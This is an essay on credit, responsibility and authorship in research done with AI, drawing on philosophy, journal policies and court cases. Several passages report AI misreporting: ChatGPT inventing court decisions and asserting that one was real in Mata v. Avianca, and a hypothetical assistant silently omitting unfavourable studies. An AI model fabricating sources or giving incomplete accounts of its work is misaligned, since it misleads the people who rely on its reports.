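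A mathematician who asks something nobody had thought to ask has contributed before the model starts. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines someone who chooses the problem, designs hundreds or even thousands of prompts, guides the exploration and selects the final argument. A person who buys a finished paper does none of this, but readers can't tell from the paper who did this work. In Dolores-Cuenca's scenario, the paper mill chooses the questions as well.

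### Subtracting what the tools can do

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes judging a paper as a human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. This rule doesn't require anyone to find out who used AI. What remains may include the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept, the organisation of a theory and the acceptance of responsibility for the mathematics. Guo compares AI to high-speed rail, which lets people travel much farther but doesn't determine where they go.

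Under this rule, choosing a good question earns a lot of credit, but routine checking earns little because Guo lists local logical checks and formal verification among the tools' strengths. An explanation earns credit if it organises a theory or reveals a structure, but not if it only fills in omitted steps or tidies the notation.

The rule is stricter than it may look. Craven's *Where will all the papers go?* (2026) describes a mathematician who already knows the outline of her proof. Her language model finds a 1990s paper that almost contains one of her lemmas, and a counterexample that saves her weeks of trying to prove something false. Craven regards every line of the finished proof as human, but Guo would still subtract any line that a standard tool could have written.

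Guo's rule measures what a paper adds to what anyone could get by asking a model. This is very different from Sosa's view, on which a shot is no less skilful if a machine could also have hit the target. A journal or hiring committee may well want to know what a paper adds, but it shouldn't treat that as a measure of the person's ability.

The credit left after subtraction also shrinks as the tools improve. Guo published the rule in August 2026. If 6.2 Astra now counts as a standard tool, Khanna, Putterman and Song would get no credit for the main ideas of the minimum-spanning-tree paper, or for choosing a problem that was already famous. They would be left with their responsibility for the paper and any simplification that a model couldn't have made. Choosing problems may soon stop earning credit at all, since some of the experts Dolores-Cuenca spoke to have students working on algorithms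 that predict which problems are important. Evaluators would also have to use the tools of a particular date, because a model trained on a published paper may be able to reproduce all of it.

### The public's interest and the signature

Juhász (2026), in *AI and Mathematics*, thinks the goal of mathematics is to advance public knowledge and understanding, not to give researchers a rewarding journey. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but insist that what matters is the human process of running experiments. A human proof could still have special value, as handcrafted products do.

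So nobody should reserve a question for humans merely to preserve the familiar way of working. Checking and explaining still matter on this view, because the public gains most from a checkable, human-readable proof whose techniques others can study and generalise. The unique games proof, as Moshkovitz described it, had the certificate but was barely readable, so whoever rewrites it will do the public a service. But Juhász's analogy is a better argument for using AI than for any answer about who deserves recognition, because patients who want the cure as soon as possible can still object if the wrong person collects the prize.

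In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) sees no good reason to let a machine prove Lemma 3.2 but forbid it to prove Theorem A, and he is happy for an AI to suggest the key idea of a proof. But he won't put his name on an argument merely because it sounds convincing. He has to understand what he uses and be able to explain it.

He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because their errors are correlated. Even with Lean, someone must check that the formal statement expresses the mathematics people claim it does. If an AI answered a question that had bothered him for years, he would consider the work unfinished until he understood why the answer is true.

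Idrissi therefore expects most from the mathematician in checking and explaining, whereas Guo puts great weight on choosing the question. Idrissi also values creating concepts above solving a recognised open problem. His rule helps decide when someone is ready to sign a paper, but Mongardi's buyer could satisfy it after enough study, so it can't be used to decide who should get the recognition for finding the proof.

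Idrissi mentions David Bessis's argument that proving a hard theorem has long served as a public sign of mathematical achievement, including the less visible achievement of developing the language needed to state the theorem. A proof is good evidence of such achievement only as long as machines can't produce it.

### Human work inside the AI's answer

The argument over prompters and buyers leaves out the people whose earlier work the AI used. An elliptic curve is given by a certain kind of cubic equation. Its rank is the number of independent rational points needed to construct all the others, up to a finite number of exceptions. Mathematicians took more than 18 years to get from a curve of rank at least 28 to one of rank at least 29. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, reports that in September 2026 Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell presented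 curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days. They know the field well, but they gave an internal version of Claude a relatively simple prompt.

In a video quoted in another post by theHigherGeometer (2026), the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo complained that someone else had to "reverse engineer" Claude's examples before people learned that the examples used work by Noam Elkies and by Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun. Two days after that post, theHigherGeometer (2026) announced that Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32.

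Mathematicians build on each other's methods all the time and are expected to credit them. A mathematician who deliberately uses Elkies's method knows to cite him, but one who receives a curve from a model may not know which method produced it, so she can leave him out without meaning to take his credit. Juhász notes that people also do this to each other when they forget a conversation, later "independently" rediscover the idea in it, and believe it is theirs. He compares this to a model that has the conversation in its training data.

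If Lozano-Robledo is right, checking an AI's result has to include finding out where its ideas came from, which a Lean certificate doesn't show. An explanation of the result should also say whose methods made it possible. Choosing a good question doesn't earn anyone credit for the human work that went into the answer. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published with the October 6 results, OpenAI committed to better citations and exposition in future releases.

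The analyst has a smaller version of this problem. She can name Bob and Carol in her memo because the assistant cited them. But if the assistant got the idea of connecting their findings from a sleep researcher's blog post and didn't cite it, she will probably think the idea was the assistant's, and her director may think it was hers.

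## Responsibility: who answers for a conclusion reached with AI

Suppose the analyst's memo is wrong. The district followed its advice, moved the first lesson from 7:30 to 8:30 and rewrote its bus timetable, but two years later grades haven't changed. A reviewer then finds that the assistant had left out six sound studies that gave reason to expect this result. In case C, the analyst adopted the assistant's summary unchanged, so the mistake began with the assistant and she carried it into the memo. Her director wants to know who is responsible.

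### Shoemaker's three senses

The philosopher David Shoemaker argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that "responsible" has three meanings, and he later built a book on them. Talbert (2016), in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review that shares the book's title, explains the three:

- Attributability: an action is attributable to someone if it reveals her character, meaning what she cares about and is committed to. Others respond with admiration or disdain.
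- Answerability: someone is answerable for an action if it reflects her judgement about reasons. Others can ask why she did this instead of something else, and approve or disapprove of the answer.
- Accountability: someone is accountable for an action if it shows how much regard she has for other people. Others respond with gratitude or anger.

In case C, attributability depends on the analyst's habits. If she copies summaries into memos every week, her carelessness is part of her character, but doing it once, on a day with four deadlines, reveals very little about it.

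She is answerable for relying on the assistant instead of reading the studies, because that was her own judgement. But she never judged that two favourable studies outweighed six unfavourable ones. For Shoemaker, an answerable person must be able to weigh the reasons on the other side, and she didn't know there were any. Like the judge who signs a clerk's draft, she still has to respond if her director demands a justification, but she has no good one to give. She may also be accountable, if she knew that the director was counting on her to check.

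Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues against Shoemaker that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Shoemaker had compared two marriages. In one, George ignores his wife Martha's hints and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she discovers his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is merely answerable in the first case and accountable in the second. Smith changes the first case so that Martha finally loses her temper over the carnations. George has done nothing new, so it would be strange if he now bore a different kind of responsibility.

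Smith's view helps with case C because it covers omissions, including ones that nobody consciously chose. The analyst may never have decided to leave the studies unopened. But if opening them didn't strike her as worth doing, that reflects her judgement, and the director can ask her to defend it.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that when a machine goes wrong, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. An ordinary machine's manual specifies what the machine will do, and this transfers control from the maker to the operator. But a machine that learns while it is in use changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor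 for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have foreseen this, so Matthias concludes that it can't fairly be blamed.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons of its own. He argues that its programmers are not responsible if they warned of the risk or couldn't have predicted the choice, and neither is the commander, who didn't pick the target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is too independent for his commander to control fully and too young to bear the blame.

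In case C, the assistant's report could do harm only through a person, because it changed no bus timetable until the analyst put its conclusion in her memo. Matthias considers making such a person responsible in a footnote about a system that looks for cancer cells in places without a senior pathologist. He writes that a human expert could verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but a clinic with such an expert wouldn't need the machine. His objection applies less to research assistants, since checking an argument often takes much less time than finding one. Still, the analyst gains less from delegating the work if she has to repeat more of it.

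Sparrow doubts that giving a person the final decision is enough. A fighter pilot may decide whether to fire, but he has only seconds and relies on a display in which an AI has marked certain aircraft as hostile. The analyst had far more control over what she asserted than the pilot has over what he shoots at, because she had days and could have opened the sources or made a weaker claim.

In *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing*, Gubka, Mindt and Schneider (2025) discuss enhancements, such as neural implants, that let people outsource epistemic work to AI. They argue that a researcher who does this is no less responsible for mistakes in the final product, though the group that designed, marketed and sold the enhancement may sometimes share the responsibility. If researchers remain responsible when they use an implant, they should be at least as responsible when they use an AI assistant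 in a browser.

Whether their claim holds up against Matthias's argument depends on the mistake. If the report misquotes Bob's paper, the analyst could have caught the error by spending two minutes with the paper, and she is about as much to blame as if she had misread it herself. But suppose the company updated the model overnight and the new version ignored every study from before 2015. The analyst checked the citations, ran a search of her own and noticed nothing wrong. It would be harsh to blame her as much as someone who had excluded those studies herself, so if responsibility means blame, outsourcing has reduced her responsibility.

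The analyst still has to answer for the memo. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The parents can demand an explanation, and it would be appalling for the driver to call it bad luck and walk away. According to Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if he caused it and was obliged to guard against harms of that kind, even if he did everything the obligation required. Shoemaker disagrees, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. Kiener's view seems closer to what a director would expect. The analyst put a false claim in the memo, and guarding against false claims is part of her job, so she owes the district an explanation and a correction even if nobody could have done better.

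Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsible people, not a gap in responsibility. For a self-driving lorry, they might include the engineers, testers and compliance officers, the designers of the driver's display, and the user. One practical problem is that each can blame the others.

In *Scientific Muse and Misuse*, Cohen Ganot (2025) proposes control as the basis for both authorship and legal liability, and would sometimes make AI companies liable for misconduct in research that used their systems. The company behind the analyst's assistant controls how the product searches and what the advertising promises, among other things. It warned her that the assistant can make mistakes, but the warning was too general to help her know where to be careful. If the company knew that the new version ignored older studies and didn't mention this, it deserves much of the blame. She would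 still be responsible for making easy checks, just as an inspector who misses a crack isn't excused because a second inspector missed it too.

### Blame for mistakes, less credit for successes

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) observe that someone can deserve blame for a bad result through carelessness alone, but deserves credit for a good one only by showing some effort or talent, or making a sacrifice. People who put little effort into using AI are therefore to blame when its output does harm, but earn little credit when it does good.

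Both standards are older than AI, and each looks fair on its own. A man who passes on a stock tip to his sister without checking it is at fault if she loses her savings, but getting rich from it wouldn't make her brother a great investor.

Giving people little credit for correct work done with AI but blaming them for errors can be unfair when they have no choice about using it. Suppose the district gives the analyst an assistant and raises her quota from three memos a week to ten. The district benefits from the correct memos, for which she earns little credit, and blames her for the wrong one, although nobody could check ten memos a week properly. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect AI to create such "achievement gaps", in which work goes well but no worker can claim the success. In this case, much of the blame belongs to whoever set the quota.

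The asymmetry also shrinks when the user puts in more effort. In case B, the analyst's checking takes skill, so it earns her some credit, and if a mistake slips past a careful check, she has not been negligent. Case C is the only one in which she earns no credit if the conclusion is right and is negligent if it is wrong.

The analyst in case C might earn more credit if using an AI resembled leading a research team. *Authorship without writing* compares some uses of language models, under specific conditions, to the role of a senior author, who guides a project and vouches for its integrity but may not write any of the text. The comparison suits someone who directs the AI closely and checks its output, but not the analyst, who asked one question.

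Public opinion partly fits this pattern. Earp, Porsdam Mann and Liu asked people in several countries, including China and Singapore, to judge users of AI. Participants generally gave users of a personalised model more credit for a beneficial output than users of a standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful outputs, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. British participants also blamed people more if they used any language model than if they used none.

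### Authorial warrant, claim by claim

Mirończuk's *When disclosure rules are not enough* (October 2026) says that to take responsibility for work that used AI, researchers need authorial warrant for each claim in their contribution, meaning they can understand, justify and defend it. The practical test is whether they can reconstruct the reasoning without treating the model's output as sufficient justification, though they don't have to be able to produce the result from scratch.

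How much a researcher has to check depends on what she delegates. Routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, doesn't normally affect the substance of her judgement. In cognitive delegation, she uses the model's output to decide which sources, methods or interpretations should count. That is permissible, but she has to evaluate the output in a way that suits the task, for example by testing code against reference data or comparing an interpretation with alternatives.

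The same request can be routine or not, depending on how the researcher uses the answer. Asking a model for a list of references is routine as long as she assesses every source herself and doesn't treat the list as complete. When completeness matters, she also has to search in some other way.

Completeness matters in Case A, even though the case looks routine, because the analyst's claim that "later start times raise grades" is about the whole body of evidence. If she read only what the assistant found, she can justify saying what those studies report, but she has much less support for the general claim. She could fix this with a second search or a narrower claim.

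Case B is cognitive delegation with evaluation. The analyst passes the test if she can explain, without using the assistant, why a finding about university students should apply to twelve-year-olds. She can pass even though she wouldn't have thought of the argument herself.

In case C, she cannot answer when the director asks why the memo ignores the unfavourable studies. She may still have good grounds for parts of the memo. If she reads in Bob's paper how he measured sleep, which may take only twenty minutes, she can defend the sentence about Bob.

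Oddly, the test gives the analyst in case D warrant if she can now reconstruct the argument that start times matter, even if the assistant's confident tone originally changed her mind. Smith mentions the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on moral judgement, which suggests that the justifications people offer are often rationalisations of what they already believe. The director may not mind, since a good argument supports the memo whenever the analyst found it. When she found it matters more to the analyst if she wants to know whether she changed her own mind. Mirończuk advises researchers to consider such questions before they start working with a model. This would help the analyst, because she could write down her view and her reasons before asking the assistant.

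Mirończuk also suggests questioning researchers live, without AI, about their evidence, assumptions and choice of methods. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested how well this measures warrant.

### Are human co-authors held to the same standard?

A physician who runs a clinical trial can leave the statistics to a statistician and doesn't have to understand the regression. It may seem unfair that the analyst has to understand what her assistant did.

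Neil Levy's *Responsibility is not required for authorship* describes how often human co-authors can't answer for their papers and offers three possible responses. Journals could stop requiring authors to be accountable. They could enforce the requirement and demote many current authors to a lesser status Levy calls "authorship-lite". Or they could hold each author accountable only for her own contribution, which Levy thinks would change current practice least.

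Mirończuk holds that every claim needs a person who has warrant for it. When a physician and a statistician work together, the physician has warrant for the medical claims and the statistician for the statistical ones. If an AI does the statistics instead, nobody has warrant for the statistical claims, because in his view a model can't understand or defend a claim. The physician then has to acquire the warrant or find a colleague who has it. The standard is the same in both cases, but harder to meet for someone who works alone with an AI.

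This reply is weaker for radically collaborative research, in which nobody answers for some claims even though the whole team is human. Either those papers fail Mirończuk's test, or a good track record can make up for a lack of understanding, in an AI as well as in people.

A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would raise a similar problem. It would be strange to forbid mathematicians to assert the theorem until they could explain why the proof works. Perhaps someone who asserts a theorem only has to say how she knows it is true, and has to reconstruct the argument only if she claims to explain why it is true.

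People seem to judge AI users more harshly. Mirończuk discusses a 2023 experiment in which Niszczota and Conway asked 402 Americans about a researcher who delegated part of a project. Participants found it less acceptable to delegate to a language model than to a PhD student, and trusted the researcher less to oversee later projects. They weren't told whether the researcher had verified the work, so their preference is partly reasonable, since a PhD student can usually explain what she did and will face consequences if she made it up.

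### What disclosure achieves

Most journals require authors to disclose their use of AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and 2 allowed it without disclosure. Signs of AI-written text increased at about the same rate whether or not a journal had a policy.

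He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76 of them, about 0.1%, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. In early 2023 the rate was only 0.01%, and by the first three months of 2025 it had reached 0.43%. Even then, they estimate, only one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 or so that showed statistical signs of it. Their method can't distinguish a polished sentence from a generated one, and it may mistake formulaic or non-native English for AI text. They also didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some policies may have been too new to have any effect.

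He and Bu suggest that authors may not understand the rules, or may fear that reviewers will doubt their originality. The credit-blame asymmetry gives authors another reason not to disclose AI use, because they may lose credit for the good parts of a paper while still being blamed for the bad parts.

Disclosure was much more common in a recent sample of mathematics papers. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked all 152 new papers that appeared in two fields on the preprint server arXiv between September 14 and 18, 2026. He found no statement about AI in 85 (55.9%), while 53 (34.9%) reported using AI for the mathematics itself, 8 mentioned only uses such as language editing, and 6 said that no AI had been used. So about 40% disclosed some use, compared with He and Bu's 0.43% eighteen months earlier. The two samples differ too much for a strict comparison, but disclosure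 is clearly no longer rare in these fields.

De Bie wrote to the authors individually. By the time he published his count, he had received 33 replies, some of them generated by AI. He asks authors to state which model they used, which theorem or lemma it helped with, and whether they used it for exploration, proof or review.

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to make such detail compulsory. He was on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms that received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him were poor and relied heavily on AI. One received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. The people who submitted another admitted they had never read it. They were testing whether a generated paper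 could get past the referees and planned to train their model on the referees' comments.

SODA already required disclosure, but Kretschmer considers its rule so vague that it is almost useless. A more detailed rule would help referees when authors are honest, because a referee who knows that a model proved Lemma 4 can read that lemma first. It would help less with people who submit papers they haven't read, since they can also lie in the disclosure. Conferences need penalties for those people, but Kretschmer reports that authors who broke the rule rarely faced any.

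The social scientist Robert Braun has proposed a framework called CRediT-AI in an essay for *Nature*. Researchers would specify where AI had shaped each human contribution, and people would remain responsible for all scientific claims, according to *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, a summary from his institute, IHS in Vienna. Readers would at least know whom to ask about a claim, though not whether that person could answer.

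Mirończuk's main complaint about disclosure is that it tells readers what happened but not whether the authors understand the analysis. "We used a model to analyse the data" can be true either way. He would rather have authors confirm that they followed their field's accepted practices for checking AI output. They could lie about that too, but being asked at least draws their attention to the checking.

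### Signing what nobody has read

Courts reached a firm rule earlier than journals did. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York. His lawyer Steven Schwartz researched the case with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and got the answer yes. He was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but held that they must ensure their filings are accurate. He also criticised Schwartz and LoDuca for standing by the decisions after others questioned whether they existed.

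Two years later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner was suing Alabama officials over his safety in prison. William Cranford, one of the officials' lawyers, drafted a motion. His colleague Matthew Reeves added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and Cranford didn't check them before filing the motion. Some of the cited decisions didn't exist. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded both men, along with the head of their practice group, whose name was on the motion. She removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar. She didn't sanction the firm, which had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misuse. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment had evidently not deterred other lawyers, so a more serious penalty was necessary.

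The two rulings make it harder to argue that responsibility rules single out AI users. LoDuca and Cranford had relied on experienced human colleagues, and neither judge accepted that as an excuse. Disclosing the use of ChatGPT would not have been enough either, because the lawyers had a duty to make sure that the decisions they cited existed.

Anyone with a legal database can expose an invented decision in a minute, but the analyst's director can't look up whether an assistant weighed eight studies properly. Legal reasoning is also harder to check than citations. A lawyer may confirm that every cited decision is real and still not know why those decisions support her client, and the judge may not discover this until the hearing.

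## Co-authorship: the arguments for and against counting an AI as an author

An analyst who signs a memo alone takes all the blame for it, even if an AI did most of the thinking. She might find it more honest to list the AI as her co-author. Researchers who use AI face the same choice, and their author lists affect who gets hired, promoted and funded, so journals have needed a rule.

### The rules in late 2026

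Medical journals, and many in other sciences, follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), often called the Vancouver rules. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who has done all four of these things:

- made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
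- drafted the work, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content;
- approved the final version;
- agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone investigates and resolves questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

People who meet only some of ICMJE's authorship criteria go in the acknowledgements. An AI can already analyse data, draft a paper and write a sentence approving the final version. ICMJE excludes it under the accountability criterion, on the grounds that chatbots can't be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The committee announced expanded guidance on AI in ICMJE (2026). The new section, *Use of AI by Authors*, repeats the exclusion and warns that hiding the use of AI may count as misconduct.

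The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, gives the same reason. COPE (2023) adds that AI tools can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements because they are not legal entities. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's more recent retraction guidelines recommend retracting papers that misrepresent how they were produced, including papers with undisclosed AI involvement.

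The preprint server arXiv also tells authors not to list AI tools as co-authors. One of its reasons, quoted by Price (2023) in *AI*, is that a program can't agree to arXiv's terms and conditions. Each author takes full responsibility for all of a paper's contents, however they were generated. Authors risk a year's suspension for posting unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. But CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv would not suspend a whole collaboration of thousands, and would leave it to find the member who posted the paper without clearance.

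US copyright law also requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image with his AI system, the Creativity Machine, listed as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025. It pointed to parts of the statute that make little sense for a machine, such as those that tie a copyright's length to the author's lifetime. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. People can still claim copyright in work they make with AI's help, though the Copyright Office says that writing prompts is not normally enough.

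### The argument from contribution

Neil Levy points out in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* that researchers already ask language models to object to their arguments, and then to answer the objections. A person who did this could earn co-authorship at many reputable journals, at least in some contexts. By late 2026 there were much stronger examples, such as the minimum-spanning-tree paper, for which a model generated all the main ideas. The argument has three steps:

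1. A person who made this contribution would deserve to be listed as an author.
2. Whether a contribution deserves a listing depends on what it adds to the work, not on who or what made it.
3. So an AI that makes the same contribution deserves to be listed.

Pär Segerdahl, who edits The Ethics Blog at a research ethics centre in Uppsala, doubts that an AI makes intellectual contributions. Researchers have to judge whether an objection is valid and then defend themselves or change their minds, and Segerdahl thinks ChatGPT only generates text that resembles this. That was easier to accept when models mostly suggested objections. A student who guesses the right formula but can't say why it holds has still contributed the formula, and a model that finds the formula and proves it has contributed more.

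Step 2 is more doubtful. ICMJE treats authorship as bringing responsibility as well as credit, so the people on an author list also undertake to answer for the paper. Step 2 would be true if the list only recorded who did what. Similarly, a ten-year-old might suggest a clause that everyone agrees to put in a contract, but she still couldn't be a party to the contract.

### The conservative view

van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, defend what they call the conservative view, that ChatGPT is not an author. They contrast it with a liberal view, on which ChatGPT is one, and a moderate view, on which people can treat it as one without crediting it with beliefs.

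One definition holds that an author is someone who engages in normal writing. She knows that she is writing and what she is writing about, her text is about something, and the words are her own. She usually also addresses readers and wants to affect them, but neither is essential. The requirement that the words be her own comes from St Bonaventure, who distinguished authors from copyists, compilers and commentators.

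They also say that people use the concept of an author to keep track of whose work is good, and to know whom to ask for an explanation and whom to praise, pay or sue. It also helps readers judge how seriously to take a text, since a declaration of war means more from a president than from a child.

They argue that ChatGPT can't be an author because it has no beliefs, knowledge or intentions, can't assert or promise anything, and can't take responsibility for its texts. Whether an AI can assert things is a question about testimony. Promising bears more directly on authorship, because the ICMJE requires authors to agree to be accountable. An assistant can write "I agree to be accountable for this paper," but nobody could hold it to that, and its maker may withdraw the model next year.

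The argument about belief is partly out of date. Van Woudenberg and colleagues say that word probabilities explain ChatGPT's output well enough without beliefs. They add that ChatGPT has no senses, so its sentence "some apples are red" doesn't come from contact with apples. But an AI research assistant opens and reads pages, so what it writes about a study does depend on the study. Van Woudenberg and colleagues also note that ChatGPT says it has no beliefs when asked, but this is weak evidence because a developer could train a model to say the opposite.

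Authors don't have to believe what they write. A philosopher can publish the best argument she can find for a view she rejects, and a scientist whose colleagues outvoted her on a paper's conclusion is still one of its authors. It is harder to be an author without intentions, but it is also less clear that an AI system that pursues a research task for an hour lacks anything like them. Van Woudenberg and colleagues say that the decisive difference between ChatGPT and a human author is normative, by which they mean that ChatGPT can't take part in practices such as answering for a claim or deserving blame.

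The philosopher Robert Pennock also makes responsibility central in American Scientist (2024). Worn brakes can be responsible for a crash in the sense of causing it, but only the mechanic can be to blame. Pennock sees a scientific author more as someone who authorises a report than as someone who writes it. He compares signing a paper to endorsing a cheque, since the signer confirms that she has checked the data and calculations and will stand by them. In his subtitle he describes his chatbot as "not (yet)" a co-author, and he leaves open that a future AI could take responsibility and earn the credit.

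In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a poster at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Caparelli Piochi lists four things an AI can't do: sign a copyright transfer, testify in a misconduct investigation, face sanctions for fabrication, and respond to critics after publication. The last is too strong, because current assistants can write good replies to critics. But nobody can oblige them to reply, or penalise them for replying badly.

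Van Woudenberg and colleagues argue that neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI is the author of ChatGPT's texts. A company that builds a model is responsible for making such texts possible, but this differs from an author's responsibility, much as a publisher's does. In their view, the text has no author until someone adopts it. They imagine a snail that leaves a trail on a beach reading "I love you." The trail isn't a declaration, but it becomes one if your partner writes "Really! —Elizabeth" next to it.

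By this standard, the analyst in case C becomes the author of the assistant's text when she signs the memo. But adopting a text doesn't earn her credit for it. Van Woudenberg and colleagues open with the example of Alice, whose A+ essay turns out to be ChatGPT's work. If signing the essay is enough to adopt it, Alice is answerable for its claims, but she doesn't deserve the teacher's praise for its insight. The theory can therefore establish who is answerable for a text without establishing who did the thinking.

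### Levy's reply and the rejoinder

Levy accepts that an AI can't answer for a paper, but replies that many human authors can't either, especially in radically collaborative research. He thinks the ICMJE criteria would exclude many current authors, including some of the committee's own members. arXiv's enforcement of its policy supports him, since the policy holds every signatory fully responsible, but arXiv would not in practice suspend thousands of physicists.

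Levy's three options have different consequences for AI. If journals drop the accountability requirement, Levy says we may have to accept that AIs can be authors and that some already should be. If journals require every author to answer for the whole paper, they exclude AIs along with many humans, and much important research would have no author. Levy suspects that authorship would then matter less and that the scientific community might take over accountability. If each author has to answer only for her own contribution, AIs are still excluded because they can't do even that.

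Levy doesn't choose between them. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog goes further, arguing that people should acknowledge that AIs do work that would earn a human authorship, though for now papers should still have some human authors.

Levy's argument shows at most that authors needn't answer for a whole paper. It doesn't rule out requiring them to answer for their own part, which would be enough to exclude AI. But if one author answers for the data and another for the statistics, and an AI made the inference that connects them, nobody answers for the inference. ICMJE makes humans responsible for whatever AI contributes, so dividing responsibility this way would require a particular person to answer for the AI's part as well as her own.

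Gert Helgesson and William Bülow replied to Levy in the same journal. According to The Ethics Blog's summary, they hold that the local option is the correct reading of the ICMJE criterion. On this reading, no one is responsible for an entire study, but all authors must help with an investigation if someone suspects a mistake or misconduct. They must also speak up if they suspect a problem in a colleague's part, during the research or after publication.

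Helgesson had earlier defended a similar position in *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* (Helgesson and Eriksson, 2017), which argues that it is unreasonable to hold each author of a fraudulent paper morally responsible for all aspects of it. According to The Ethics Blog (2018), Helgesson and Eriksson also found the wording of the accountability criterion ambiguous, with three possible readings.

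Levy's argument depends on two premises. The first is that if authorship requires responsibility, each author must be able to answer for the whole paper. The second is that many genuine authors can't. Helgesson and Bülow accept the second premise but reject the first.

They seem right to deny it. Levy considers reading the accountability criterion as requiring only that an author be able to set up procedures for checking the work. He rejects this reading as too weak, because a research coordinator who took no part in the study could do that. But an author has to meet all four ICMJE criteria, and the coordinator fails the first because she made no substantial contribution, so the accountability criterion doesn't need to exclude her as well.

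On this milder reading, it is less obvious why an AI can't be accountable. It can point out a suspicious column in a colleague's spreadsheet, rerun an analysis and produce a log of what it did. A professor with something to hide might be less helpful. But the AI doesn't owe anyone this help. If the professor refuses to hand over the data, the university can discipline him, but if the model doesn't help, the investigators have to turn to its user or its maker. A more capable model still wouldn't be accountable unless people found a way to hold it to an obligation.

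### The user as senior author

Whether the AI is an author is a separate question from whether the person who used it is one. Hurshman and colleagues argue in *Authorship without writing* that, under specific conditions, a person can be an author even if the AI wrote the complete draft, because her role is like that of a senior author, such as the head of a laboratory. They conclude that journals should either accept this use of AI as legitimate authorship or fundamentally revise their criteria.

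The ICMJE criteria partly support treating the user as an author, because they allow an author to review a draft critically instead of writing it. A user who designed the study, corrected the AI's draft, approved the result and accepts accountability for it would qualify. Asking for a paper and liking the result wouldn't be enough, just as general supervision of a research group doesn't make a professor an author.

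But the head of a laboratory is seldom the only author. The doctoral student who ran the experiments is also listed, often first, so readers can tell that the head didn't do all the work. If an AI does the student's work, only the user's name appears, and readers may give her the student's share of the credit as well. So the analogy can support calling her an author of the paper, but not the originator of its ideas.

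The professor can also rely on colleagues, but someone who works alone with an AI has none. ICMJE expects authors to know which co-author is responsible for which part and to have confidence in their co-authors' integrity. And people who already think laboratory heads get too much credit may take the analogy as a reason to tighten the rules for both.

### Recording what the AI did

Supporters of AI authorship can fairly complain that if papers list only humans, the humans get the credit for the AI's work. Caparelli Piochi warns that this gives researchers a reason to hide what the AI did.

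In 1996 Pennock proposed that papers list what each person did, as film credits do. An AI would appear there as a tool, just as film credits mention Panavision equipment. That suits a program that cleans the data, but listing a model as equipment understates its role if it produced the main idea.

Caparelli Piochi offers a finer scale with four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | How the paper records it |
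| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | Carries out specified computations, as AlphaFold does in predicting the structure of proteins | Citation or mention in the methods section |
| Assistant | Suggests options, and a person decides | Acknowledgement with details of the model |
| Collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and a person validates them | Structured statement of the AI's contribution |
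| Autonomous discoverer | Produces the core findings itself | Mandatory AI contributor section and a human accountability statement |

Caparelli Piochi considers the boundary between assistant and collaborator the important one. That boundary is a sensible place to say that an AI is no longer only a tool, although under this proposal only humans are authors at any level.

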